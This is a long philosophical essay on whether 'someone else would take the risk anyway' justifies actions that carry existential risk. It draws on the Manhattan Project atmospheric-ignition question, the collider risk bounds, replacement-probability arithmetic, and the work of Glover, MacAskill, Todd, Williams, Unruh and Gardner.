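# If Others Will Take the Risk Anyway: Counterfactual Reasoning in Existential-Risk Decisions

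## The argument that someone else will take the risk anyway

The replacement argument is the claim that refusing to take a risk achieves little, because someone else will take it. It matters most for existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Whether the argument is sound depends partly on ethics and partly on what other people would really have done. In an early case, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, asked between 1942 and 1945 whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the Earth's atmosphere.

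### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes the transcript of a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, described how the question arose. In 1942, Edward Teller, one of about eight physicists working at Berkeley, pointed out that the heat of a fission bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the energy released by this fusion heated the neighbouring air enough to make it fuse too, the reaction could in principle spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, called this "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

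Emil Konopinski then worked through the physics at Los Alamos, and in 1946 he, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the result. For the burning to spread, each newly heated region of air must gain more energy from fusion than it loses. Very hot air loses energy mainly through radiation from its electrons. Wherever their knowledge was uncertain, the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at the worst point. No bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to near that temperature.

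Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the physicists who analysed the risk gave no probability of catastrophe, nor any result from which a reader could derive one. They conceded a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way than they had analysed, and they asked for further work. But when a radiation physicist revived the fear in 1975, Bethe replied that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Hours before the first test, code-named Trinity, on 16 July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, disliked this at first but later decided that the talk had calmed people's nerves, according to *Thirty Minutes Before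 the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test.

Compton seems to have been less at ease. Bethe said that Compton never saw the calculations and that the idea went on haunting him. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in the Sunday supplement *The American Weekly*. She quoted him as saying that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". She also reported, without quoting him, that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had come out above about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less.

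The number deserves little trust. Nobody has found a calculation that could have produced it, and accounts of it vary. Horgan gives it as one in three million, nine times smaller than in Buck's text. Bethe's two explanations do not fit together well. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 he suggested to Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and called it far too large. Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure, because he never corrected Buck even though her story portrayed him as having gambled with the future of humanity. Perhaps Compton named a limit without basing it on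 a calculation. Ball's point casts more doubt on the interview than on the quotations, because words that Buck copied from the memoir would still be Compton's.

So the episode is a better example of the reasoning people fall back on when they think they might be risking the world than of scientists knowingly taking that risk. By the time of the test, the people who had done the calculations did not think they were taking it. Compton and Oppenheimer pressed on while the calculations were under way because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Compton reportedly said that Nazi rule would be better than the end of mankind, but he did not address an awkward possibility. If a fission bomb could have ignited the atmosphere, a German one would have done it as readily as an American one, and by standing aside the Americans might only have changed whose bomb it was.

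### The premises and the terms

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. An actor can take a step that carries some chance of an existential catastrophe.
2. If the actor refuses, someone else will take the same step, or one much like it.
3. The other party's step would be at least as dangerous.
4. If the actor goes ahead, the other party will not add a second risk on top.
5. The danger of a step counts against taking it only to the extent that taking it makes catastrophe more likely than it would otherwise have been.

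Conclusion: the danger gives this actor no reason to refuse.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Premise 5 is the moral one, and it relies on a counterfactual: what would have happened had the actor chosen otherwise. The rest are claims about the world. Premise 4 is the one people most often leave unstated, but without it, an actor who goes ahead may expose the world to two risks instead of one.

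Under Premise 2, if the first actor refuses to take the risk, a replacement will take it. This is too strong, because nobody knows for certain what a rival will do. A more careful version uses a replacement probability, *q*, which is the chance that someone else takes the risk if the first actor refuses. The original argument holds if *q* is 1 and fails completely if *q* is 0. In most real cases *q* is somewhere in between, so refusing reduces the danger by an amount that depends on *q*.

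Estimating *q* requires predicting what a rival would do if the first actor refused, which no one has observed at the time of choosing. It is easy to mistake *q* for the chance that a rival is already at work. A rival may be working only because the first actor is, and may lose interest, money or political backing once the first actor stops. A rival who has done nothing so far may also start once the first actor refuses.

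The value of *q* can also change over time, so an argument about replacement can get a programme started and then stop being true long before the programme ends. By July 1945 Germany had surrendered, and the replacement that had driven the project was gone. The pressure on the test date came from President Truman's upcoming meeting with Stalin at Potsdam, since a postponement would have sent him into the talks without knowing whether he had a working bomb.

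### Three forms of the argument

In the weakest form of the argument, the replacement is just as dangerous as the first actor. Suppose each would have a one in a hundred chance of destroying humanity, only one of them will act, and the second is certain to act if the first declines. The risk is then one in a hundred whatever the first actor does. This removes a reason to refuse without supplying a reason to go ahead, so the actor still needs some other motive, such as profit, curiosity or winning a war. The risk of a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere would have been a case of this kind, since nitrogen would react the same way whichever country built the bomb.

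The argument changes if the rival is more dangerous. Suppose the first actor's chance of causing a catastrophe is still one in a hundred, but the rival's is one in twenty. By going ahead, the first actor now lowers the danger by four percentage points, and refusing starts to look negligent. This is a positive case for taking the risk, and it requires a much stronger version of premise 3. The first actor must now be safer than the rival by a real margin, where before it only had to be no more dangerous, and the person vouching for that margin is usually the one who wants to proceed. The Americans could at least have pointed to their calculations, whereas Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg gave him no final answer on whether a chain reaction might continue indefinitely.

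An actor may also argue for taking a risk now to prevent a larger one later. This argument can apply even if nobody else is about to take the same step, because the actor may fear a different danger, as when a state builds a weapon so that an enemy will not be the only one to have it. When the dangers differ, someone has to rank the outcomes before their probabilities mean much. Compton's remark about the Nazis is such a ranking. If Nazi rule would have ended one day, he was comparing a catastrophe from which humanity could recover with one from which it could not. If it would have been worldwide and permanent, it would arguably count as an existential catastrophe itself, and his preference becomes harder to defend.

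### What is special about existential stakes

People use the same reasoning about ordinary harms, as when an arms dealer says the customer would have bought the rifles elsewhere. Why should existential risk need separate treatment?

Part of the answer is that extinction allows no second attempt. Societies manage most hazards by trial and error. When a bridge falls, engineers find out why and build the next one better. An actor who wrongly believed that a rival was about to act, or that a step was nearly safe, can usually discover the mistake and bear the consequences. After an extinction, nobody is left to do either, so the estimates, including the estimate of *q*, have to be good enough the first time.

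The risk also falls on people who never agreed to it. Everyone alive in July 1945 had a stake in whether the air could burn, yet few people outside the project had heard of the question before Buck's article appeared fourteen years later, and the 1946 report stayed secret until 1973. Kent makes the same complaint about the later Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this would not happen. But physicists and administrators also decided how small the chance had to be, and Kent objects that they did so without involving the public or specialists in risk.

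Kent's figures from that dispute show that even a tiny probability of catastrophe can mean many expected deaths. One group of physicists argued from the observed rate of supernovae that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million. With roughly six billion people alive, that bound still allows for up to 120 expected deaths. Another group's most cautious bound, 1 in 100,000, allows for 60,000, and Compton's three in a million gives 18,000. The first group also said that their bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million runs of ten years each, and 50 million times 2 in 100 million is 1, so the bound was compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth at some point in that time.

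Kent stresses that these are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it, and the true figure may well be zero. He calculates that consistency with established policy on radiation hazards would require a risk of no more than about one in a thousand trillion per year, even if future generations are given no weight, and he admits that arguments giving that degree of confidence may be very hard or impossible to find. Still, a small probability multiplied by the number of people alive is hard to dismiss, and this matters for the replacement argument. Suppose a step carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, whoever takes it, and *q* is 95 percent. Refusing lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 2,000, even though someone else will probably take the step. For eight billion people, that prevents four million expected deaths. The same calculation supports going ahead when the actor really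 is a little safer than the replacement, because an equally small reduction in risk is then worth just as much.

### Where the disagreement lies

There are four main views of the argument. One is that a choice matters only for the difference it makes, so the case for refusing can disappear if someone else is likely enough to take the risk. Many people hold instead that someone else's willingness to take the risk doesn't justify taking it, just as a burglar isn't excused because another burglar was willing to do the same. A third view is that careful actors should take the risk before careless ones do. Finally, some hold that each actor must consider how all of them choose, because if several actors each reason that another will go ahead anyway, they may all take the risk when none of them wanted to.

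They disagree on four questions, and the answers depend largely on evidence. When a state or a scientist holds back, does someone else step in? Is the same risk smaller when people take it later, with more knowledge, or do other dangers accumulate during the wait? Does a second risk-taker replace the first, or add to the danger? And can decision-makers judge what others will do, when rivals keep secrets and the decision-makers themselves often benefit from a high estimate of *q*?

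## The view that only the difference one's choice makes counts

Consequentialists judge an act only by its results, so they accept the moral premise of the replacement argument and have to take the argument seriously whenever its factual premises hold. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) accepted this in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, and then tried to work out how often the facts support the argument.

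Glover's paper, which later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover noted that somebody will also always be willing to work as a hired killer, as a gas-chamber overseer at Belsen or as chief torturer for the South African police, so it seems to make no difference whether any one applicant accepts. Most people would not take the excuse seriously in such cases. Glover agreed, but he thought it very hard to refute, especially for anyone who decides mainly by consequences.

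### Replies that Glover rejected

The usual retort is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover followed the philosopher David Lyons in thinking that this does not answer the argument, because a fair description of the act has to include everything that affects its results. The question then becomes what would happen if every suitably qualified biologist accepted such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise have taken it. Nothing would change, which was the scientist's original point. Leaving other people's behaviour out of the description avoids this result but may lead to terrible decisions. For example, a state in a balance of terror that ignored how its enemies would respond might disarm alone and be destroyed.

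Lyons also appealed to fairness. If six men can push a car uphill and eight offer to help, it seems wrong for two of them to stroll alongside. Glover replied that the strollers make the pushing harder for everyone else, whereas a voter who stays at home when his party is certain to win burdens nobody. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of notes for an ethics course, objects that unfairness may be bad even when it harms nobody. The appeal to fairness hardly applies to the weapons scientist in any case, because the other candidates for his job aren't holding back. If they were, he could not say that one of them would replace him.

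Glover also did not accept a list of absolute prohibitions, because he could not see how anyone would decide what belonged on it. He denied that people should refuse to take part in a wrong that will happen anyway merely to avoid being involved, since others may suffer as a result. He thought we should accept the scientist's excuse if the choice really makes no difference to the outcome, all things considered.

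### When going ahead lowers the risk

The weapons scientist assumes that a replacement is certain and would do the same harm. For existential risks, it is better to put numbers on both. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if the first actor takes the step, *s* the chance if the replacement takes it, and *q* the replacement probability. Assume that only one of them will act, so that risks do not add up across actors, and that delay has no effect.

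If the first actor goes ahead, the chance of catastrophe is *r*. If the first actor refuses, there are two possibilities. With probability *q* the replacement steps in and brings a risk of *s*. Otherwise nobody acts, and this step causes no catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe after a refusal is therefore *q* × *s*, and going ahead lowers the total risk only if

*r* < *q* × *s*

or, put another way, only if *q* is greater than *r* / *s*.

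Suppose the first actor's risk is 4 percent and the rival's is 5 percent. The break-even value of *q* is then 4/5, or 80 percent. The table shows what happens above and below that value, along with a case in which the two actors are equally dangerous. The last column assumes that the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive and leaves out future generations.

| *r* | *s* | *q* | Risk if the first actor refuses | Effect of going ahead on the risk | Change in expected deaths |
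|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5% | 60% | 3% | adds 1 percentage point | 80 million more |
| 4% | 5% | 80% | 4% | none | none |
| 4% | 5% | 95% | 4.75% | removes 0.75 points | 60 million fewer |
| 4% | 4% | 90% | 3.6% | adds 0.4 points | 32 million more |

An actor who claims to be safer than a rival therefore has to be safer by enough to make up for the chance that nobody would otherwise have acted. Someone half as dangerous as the rival needs *q* to be above 50 percent, and someone only a tenth less dangerous needs it above 90 percent. If the rival is no more dangerous than the first actor, going ahead cannot reduce the risk, however high *q* is.

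The result is also sensitive to small errors in *q*. With risks of 4 and 5 percent, an error of one percentage point in *q* changes the estimated effect of going ahead by 0.05 percentage points of risk, or four million expected deaths. A government adviser who calls replacement "very likely" might mean 75 percent or 90 percent. Going ahead adds a quarter of a percentage point to the risk if *q* is 75 percent, but removes half a point if it is 90 percent.

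In the table's last row, someone else would take the same risk nine times out of ten, yet going ahead still adds 32 million expected deaths. For that number to fall below one, the chance that nobody else would step in would have to be less than one in 320 million, and no one can predict a rival's behavior that precisely. So a consequentialist can say that near-certain replacement makes refusing much less valuable, but not that it makes the danger irrelevant.

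In the row where *q* is 95 percent, by contrast, an actor who refuses raises the expected death toll by 60 million, so people who hold this view don't assume that refusing is the cautious choice.

### Small shares of a large harm

Glover would have called it an illusion of size to feel that 0.4 percentage points is too little to worry about when 3.6 points of risk will remain whatever happens. Famine will continue whatever one donor gives, but it doesn't follow that saving one person from it is unimportant.

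Glover also thought that people confuse two kinds of threshold. An election has an absolute threshold. A candidate whose rival has 1,000 votes loses with 999 and wins with 1,001, and a vote that doesn't change who wins has no effect on the result. Running an electric heater during a power shortage, by contrast, might lengthen everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second, which is real but too short for anyone to notice. Glover argued that such a harm counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm it contributes to, which he called the principle of divisibility.

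In his example, 100 unarmed villagers are sitting down to lunch when 100 armed bandits arrive and each takes one villager's meal. The following week the bandits have qualms. Each plate holds 100 beans, and this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No bandit noticeably harms any villager, yet the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before. Anyone who counts unnoticeable harms as zero has to say that the bandits did nothing wrong the second time.

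Extinction has an absolute threshold, since humanity either survives or it doesn't. But the probability of extinction is divisible, and an actor has only that probability to go on beforehand. Glover allowed for this when he wrote that the case for voting gets stronger as the result gets less certain. He let people treat their act as harmless only when they know it will not affect the outcome.

According to the Pomona notes, one student thought that divisibility proved too little. Everyone in Los Angeles adds to the smog, but each driver's share is so small that it may not show that any of them is doing wrong. That seems a fair point about smog, but it has much less force when one actor's share is 32 million expected deaths.

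### Side effects and spirals

Even if the scientist is certain that someone else would take the job, his decision has other results, and Glover thought that these often defeat the excuse. A scientist who turns the job down can look for more useful research, which a rival candidate with no interest in social benefit might not have done. If he accepts, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons work. Refusing on principle does a little to discredit it and lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover wrote elsewhere in the paper that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

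Glover was also suspicious of people who plan to take the job and do it badly. A scientist might reason that he can work just hard enough to avoid dismissal, so that the research goes more slowly than it would if someone keen had the job. But he would have to lie continually, and Glover doubted that many people could keep the lying to one part of their lives. The scientist might also come to despise himself, however good his reasons were.

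Some side effects reinforce themselves, in a process Glover called a spiral. When people sell a currency, for example, others lose confidence and sell too, which reduces confidence further. A vote for a small party can matter in this way even if the party has no chance of winning now, because a respectable total may persuade others to support it at the next election. Nobody knows in advance how many people it takes to start a spiral or how fast it will develop, but Glover thought that a rational consequentialist should give weight to any possibility of one.

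Spirals matter for dangerous technologies because the formula above covers only one step. Going ahead may make the next risky step seem more normal to everyone else, and refusing may make the next refusal easier. These later effects can outweigh a fraction of a point gained or lost today. A refusal could also encourage more risk-taking if it persuades bolder rivals that they face less competition.

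Glover did not claim that side effects always settle the matter. He imagined an obscure scientist with a large family, little money and hardly any chance of other work. People would have noticed if Bertrand Russell had refused to join in some common wrong, but nobody will notice this man's refusal. Glover was prepared to say that the man's reasons for accepting the job may then be stronger than his reasons for refusing it.

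### MacAskill on harmful careers

William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, applied the same reasoning to ordinary jobs, beginning with jobs that do good. Suppose Sophie, a recent graduate, would save ten lives a week as a doctor working for a charity. Such jobs are competitive, and the runner-up would have saved nine, so Sophie saves only one extra life a week by taking the job.

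MacAskill then argued that the same reasoning applies to harms as to benefits. In his example, Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and gives away much of her salary. The company harms everyone slightly by speeding up climate change, but someone else would have done her job and would probably have produced at least as much carbon dioxide. MacAskill concluded that her choice leaves nobody worse off and leaves the people who benefit from her donations better off. He added that even the likely victims of climate change would ask her to take the job if they understood the situation.

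Extinction risk, like carbon dioxide, affects everyone. An actor who meets the condition *r* < *q* × *s* lowers the chance of extinction for every person alive, and could reasonably say that they should all want the step to go ahead. However, MacAskill's claim that nobody risks being worse off holds only if someone else would certainly have taken the job. If there is a one in ten chance that the company would have left the post empty, and Sophie would emit no less than anyone else in it, then her taking the job increases expected emissions. Her donations may justify that harm, but she has to weigh them against it.

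MacAskill's strongest example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. He deliberately ran them less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Anyone who thinks it is always wrong to work for an evil organisation has to explain why nearly everybody admires him. Schindler also did for years what Glover doubted most people could do, but one remarkable man's success doesn't show that the average weapons scientist could do the same.

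MacAskill would not extend the argument to what he called reprehensible careers, such as those of a hit man, a concentration camp guard, a drug dealer or a child trafficker. His practical reasons were that a morally sensitive person could hardly bring themselves to do such work, and that anyone who did would find it harder to persuade others to give to charity and might discredit the idea. He added that moral objections that don't depend on consequences are much stronger against such careers.

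In *If you want to do the most good*, a critic writing for Oxford's Uehiro Centre replied that the practical reasons fail to separate these jobs from the ones MacAskill allowed. Many people who do terrible things think of themselves as good. The Colombian drug lord Pablo Escobar built houses, schools and health centres, and probably thought he was a national hero. Reputation doesn't separate the jobs either, since bankers were unpopular after the 2008 financial crisis, while some Mexican teenagers dream of becoming drug dealers. The critic concluded that the argument "has no moral limit to what it can justify", including dropping a nuclear bomb.

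Escobar is a better example of self-deception than of proper use of the argument. To use it honestly, he would have had to show that another drug lord would have replaced him and done more harm, and building schools does not show that. But the critic is right that side effects vary from case to case and cannot rule out a whole type of job.

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who commented on the post, suggested instead that reprehensible careers involve acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of people's rights, while the controversial ones only do harm indirectly. The critic answered with the example of ten hit men who each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill. Like Glover's bandits, each could claim to have done no serious harm alone. Another problem is that Chappell's distinction depends on rights, so people who think that only the difference one's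 choice makes counts can't use it to explain why such acts are wrong. They have to say, as Glover did, that even a dreadful act may be right if it truly makes things better, and trust that such cases are rare.

It isn't obvious which side of the boundary building a world-threatening technology would fall on. The work looks merely controversial because the builders don't intend the catastrophe and it may well never happen, but if it did, they would have killed more people than all the hit men in history.

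### The gap that the replacement leaves behind

So far the comparison has been between one actor and one replacement. Benjamin Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called this the Simple Analysis and argued that it is incomplete because it ignores where the replacement comes from. Suppose that the weapons scientist refuses and the job goes to a chemist from a vaccine laboratory. The laboratory then recruits a chemistry teacher, whom the school can't replace. The refusal has changed who does the weapons work and left a school short of a teacher. Todd called this chain of replacements the Iteration Effect, and his Sophisticated Analysis counts the consequences of every link. He still thought that the results of a job, properly counted, usually decide which career is ethically best.

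The chain can reverse the formula's answer. Suppose *r* is 4 percent, *s* is 5 percent and *q* is 95 percent, so that going ahead appears to remove 0.75 points of risk. Suppose also that the rival would pursue a different project, with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, if not needed for this one. If the first actor goes ahead, both projects happen and the total risk is about 5 percent. If the first actor refuses and does nothing else dangerous, the rival takes over the first project 95 percent of the time and otherwise pursues the second, for a total risk of about 4.8 percent. Going ahead therefore slightly increases the risk. If the rival would have spent the time preventing disasters instead, the case for going ahead would be stronger than it first looked.

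MacAskill and Todd had by then started a careers-advice organisation, and they asked for an economist's answer to a narrower question: if one more person enters a profession, how many extra jobs does that create? 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* starts from ordinary supply and demand. A new entrant pushes wages down very slightly. Some employers respond by hiring more people, and some other workers respond by going elsewhere. The number of extra jobs depends on how strongly each side reacts to wages, which economists call its elasticity:

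extra jobs = elasticity of demand / (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)

If employers and workers are equally responsive, each entrant adds half a job on average, so the replacement probability, the chance that someone else would otherwise have been employed, is about 50 percent. The article tentatively estimates that each entrant adds almost no jobs where the number of places is fixed (as in British medical schools), less than half a job in banking, between half a job and one in charities, and nearly one in highly specialised work. An expert with rare skills therefore has weak grounds for claiming that somebody else would do the same.

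A single applicant usually has no effect on how many people firms hire. But if a thousand extra applicants would change that number, each has on average a thousandth of the effect. Most make no difference, but a few lead a firm to make an extra hire, much as a few votes decide elections.

Ben Kuhn went further in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, pointing out that some firms hire every qualified person they can find, so someone who turns down a job there leaves the firm one employee short. A commenter named Paul replied that firms set their standards partly by how crowded the field is, so each extra recruit may raise the bar a little for the next one. Todd, also in the comments, put the usual figure at 0.2 to 0.8 extra jobs per entrant. That would put *q* between 20 and 80 percent, a range too wide to be much help and too low to excuse very much. These figures come mostly from theory,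 and they describe markets with many employers and applicants. They are not estimates of what one government would do if another gave up a weapon.

In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd put much less emphasis on the idea than he and his colleagues once had. He said that people were using it to dismiss the harm done by bad jobs and the benefits of good ones. The argument shows only that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, and half of a very large harm is still large. Employers may fail to fill a post, and their first choice may be much better at it than their second. He also warned that harmful work can damage a person's character and encourage others to follow. He advised people to investigate their own case, for instance by asking an employer what would happen if it couldn't hire them, rather than rely on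 a general rule.

Todd had written in a comment on Kuhn's post that 80,000 Hours had never told people that their direct effect in a harmful career was zero. In the 2015 article, he admitted that 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that a person's direct effect was typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. He apologised, and worried that some people had turned down valuable work because they thought they were replaceable. He wrote that it might have been better not to draw attention to the idea at all.

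Glover had reached much the same conclusion forty years earlier. He thought that even when the excuse is sound, it may sometimes be better not to say so in print, because most people don't reason carefully and tend to favour themselves. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had recommended similar secrecy. Glover hoped that sensible people would notice if too many others were using the excuse, and would change their behaviour in time. That may work for elections, since a party that loses one through its supporters' laziness can do better at the next, but it is less reassuring about a step that could kill everyone the first time somebody takes it.

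## The view that another's readiness to act does not justify acting

Two years before Glover published his paper, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a very similar scientist and reached a different conclusion. Williams was criticizing utilitarianism, the kind of consequentialism that judges results by how much happiness they contain. He denied that an act becomes right just because someone else is about to do something worse, though he thought that in some cases a person should probably act anyway.

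### George and Jim

In his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), Williams describes a chemist named George who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory won't go away if George refuses, and that the job will go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and will probably push the research faster. The older chemist is making the offer partly because this other man's zeal alarms him.

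In Williams's second case, Jim, on a botanical expedition, walks into the square of a small South American town. Soldiers have tied twenty villagers to a wall and are about to shoot them as a warning to people who protest against the government. The captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one villager himself. If Jim accepts, the captain will let the other nineteen go. If he declines, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim cannot overpower the soldiers, and the captives are begging him to accept.

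A utilitarian would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and would find both answers obvious. Williams thought the first answer was wrong and the second probably right, but he objected to the reasoning behind both. Utilitarians hold people just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, a doctrine Williams called negative responsibility. On this view, it doesn't matter in itself whether Jim or Pedro does the killing. Williams thought this overlooked Pedro's role. The villagers' deaths may follow from Jim's refusal, but Jim hasn't made Pedro shoot, and a captain who told him "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying. Similarly, a rival who takes a dangerous step that someone else declined has still chosen to take it.

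Williams said that utilitarianism attacks a person's integrity, by which he meant the connection between what people do and what they most deeply believe in. George's opposition to these weapons could be the kind of commitment people build their lives around. A utilitarian has to treat it as one source of satisfaction among many, and give it up whenever doing so would produce more satisfaction overall. Whether it would depends on what other people want. George could have stayed away if nobody keen had applied, but because one zealous man wants the job, George has to spend his working life on weapons he would like to see abolished. It follows that scrupulous people have to do more of their competitors' work when those competitors are more ruthless.

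Integrity alone is a weak reason to refuse when the stakes are existential. Williams himself remarked that the villagers, rightly, have no interest in Jim's integrity. People facing extinction would presumably have no interest in a scientist's integrity either.

Williams left it partly open why Jim might shoot when George should refuse, but he asked whether it matters that the people at risk are actual and present, rather than hypothetical, future or somewhere else. Jim would be helping the same people he endangers. Before he picks a victim, each villager faces certain death if he refuses and a one in twenty chance of death if he accepts, so they understandably beg him to accept. The people George might help are the unknown future victims of weapons that another chemist might have developed sooner. Nobody has asked them whether he should take the job, and George has only the older man's word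 for what the other chemist would do.

The cases also differ in what happens if the agent has misjudged the other party. In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams pointed out that in a choice like Jim's, a broken promise would leave the outcome no worse. If Jim shoots one villager and the captain then kills the rest anyway, twenty people die, just as they would have if Jim had refused. If *p* is the chance that the captain keeps his word, accepting the offer leads to 20 − 19*p* expected deaths, which is fewer than 20 whenever *p* is above zero. George, however, can make the outcome worse by misjudging his rival. If the rival would have turned the job down, or would have been lazy once he had it, George has helped to develop weapons for nothing. Someone who takes an existential risk to forestall a rival is usually in George's position, because if the rival would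 have held back, the first actor has added the whole risk.

Williams also distrusted appeals to the side effects that Glover later relied on. He complained that utilitarians accept very weak evidence for such effects when they lead to the respectable answer, as when someone claims that a single lie will make the whole world less truthful. He doubted that George would set much of a precedent, since George has no public position and other chemists have probably made up their minds already. If Williams was right, a consequentialist can't count on side effects to rule out the job, and the case against taking it needs other grounds.

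### Causing harm without making a difference

One possible source of this view is the difference between causing a harm and changing whether it happens. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, illustrates it with a case from the philosopher Fiona Woollard. Victor has two enemies, Adam and Barney. Barney is about to shoot Victor from behind a bulletproof, soundproof shield, so Adam can neither stop him nor talk him out of it. Adam wants to kill Victor himself, so he shoots first.

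Lawyers and philosophers often look for causes with the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Applied to Victor's death, it works like this:

1. Adam fires, and his bullet kills Victor.
2. Suppose Adam had not fired. Barney would have shot Victor, who would have died anyway. According to the test, Adam's shot was not a cause.
3. Suppose instead that Barney had not been there. Adam would still have killed Victor, so Barney was not a cause either.
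4. The test has therefore found no killer, although Victor is lying dead with Adam's bullet in him.

The but-for test goes wrong because Adam's shot had two effects: it killed Victor, and it stopped Barney from killing him. The test measures only their net effect, which is zero. That may be what matters to a consequentialist, but it does not tell us who killed Victor.

Unruh concludes that people can have two separate reasons not to do something harmful. One is that the act would make someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. The other is that the act would cause the harm, whatever would have happened without it. Either is enough to count against the act. Her examples, slightly adapted, fall into four groups:

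| | The person causes the harm | The person doesn't cause the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Acting otherwise would have prevented it** | Anne punches Joe and breaks his nose | Claire could have stopped Adam, the only gunman, but didn't |
| **Acting otherwise would not have prevented it** | Adam shoots Victor before Barney can | Claire could have stopped Adam but not Barney, who would have shot Victor anyway |

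Unruh argues that in the last of these cases Claire hasn't even allowed harm to Victor, because she never had a chance to save him. Adam killed Victor, so he doesn't have this defence. The replacement argument may therefore excuse some people and not others. Suppose an official can refuse a licence to one of two laboratories and knows that the other will run the same dangerous experiment regardless. If the official grants the licence, he is in Claire's position. The scientist who runs the experiment is in Adam's position and doesn't have the official's excuse, even though both would give the same estimate of *q*.

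Unruh also shows that relying on the but-for test alone leads to absurd results when the harm lies in the far future. In an example from Derek Parfit, a community adopts a risky energy policy that causes a catastrophe two centuries later. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the victims would never have been born without it, and it hasn't made them worse off. Unruh imagines a government that exploits this by moving the national holidays and rescheduling popular television programmes whenever it adopts a policy that might hurt future people, so that different people will be born. If making people worse off were the only objection to harming them, these changes would remove the objection to any long-term danger. They obviously don't, so it must also matter that the policy causes the catastrophe.

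Woollard thinks that harming people is much easier to justify if it leaves them no worse off, as when someone else would have caused the same harm. For example, it seems wrong to kill one person as a side effect of saving another, but permissible if the first person was about to be killed anyway. Unruh isn't convinced that this makes the reason against causing harm less important than the reason against making someone worse off. People who consider only whether an act makes someone worse off have a similar difficulty, because they can't explain why killing seems worse than letting die. She provisionally treats the two reasons as equally strong, but allows that their weight may vary with such things as how much someone would have to sacrifice to avoid the harm. Both philosophers agree that the reason to hold back is strongest when an act both causes harm and makes someone worse off. So the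 case for refusing is weaker if someone else would certainly cause the same harm, as the consequentialist says, but the reason against causing harm remains.

### The arms dealer and the burglar's friend

In July 2002 Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, said that Britain could close down its defence industry, but that then "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* replies with the case of some young men who come across an old person alone. One of them has decided to rob the old person, and the others can't talk him out of it. If one of the others commits the robbery instead, it would be absurd to call him blameless. The comparison is good, but the article goes too far in claiming that even consequentialists can't use Blair's argument. Consequentialists compare an act with what would have happened otherwise, and in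 Blair's example the customer would have had the weapons either way.

In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), John Gardner, who taught law and philosophy at Oxford, offered a better account of what is wrong with the arms dealer's excuse. He was inclined to think that people should care as much about other people's wrongs as about their own. If kidnappers would torture a hundred people unless he tortured one, he thought that he should probably do it. So his objection to the arms dealer did not rest on a duty to avoid doing wrong regardless of the consequences.

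Gardner argued that an arms dealer has to account for both the deals he makes and the similar deals he prevents competitors from making with the same customers. The dealer claims that the two cancel out, so he has done nothing. Gardner thought this was an evasion, because the dealer has to answer for his own deals in a way that he doesn't for his competitors'. He may still be able to justify his deals by pointing to the ones he prevented, but only if he went into the business to prevent them. Arms dealers rarely have that motive, since they want the money and mention their competitors when criticized.

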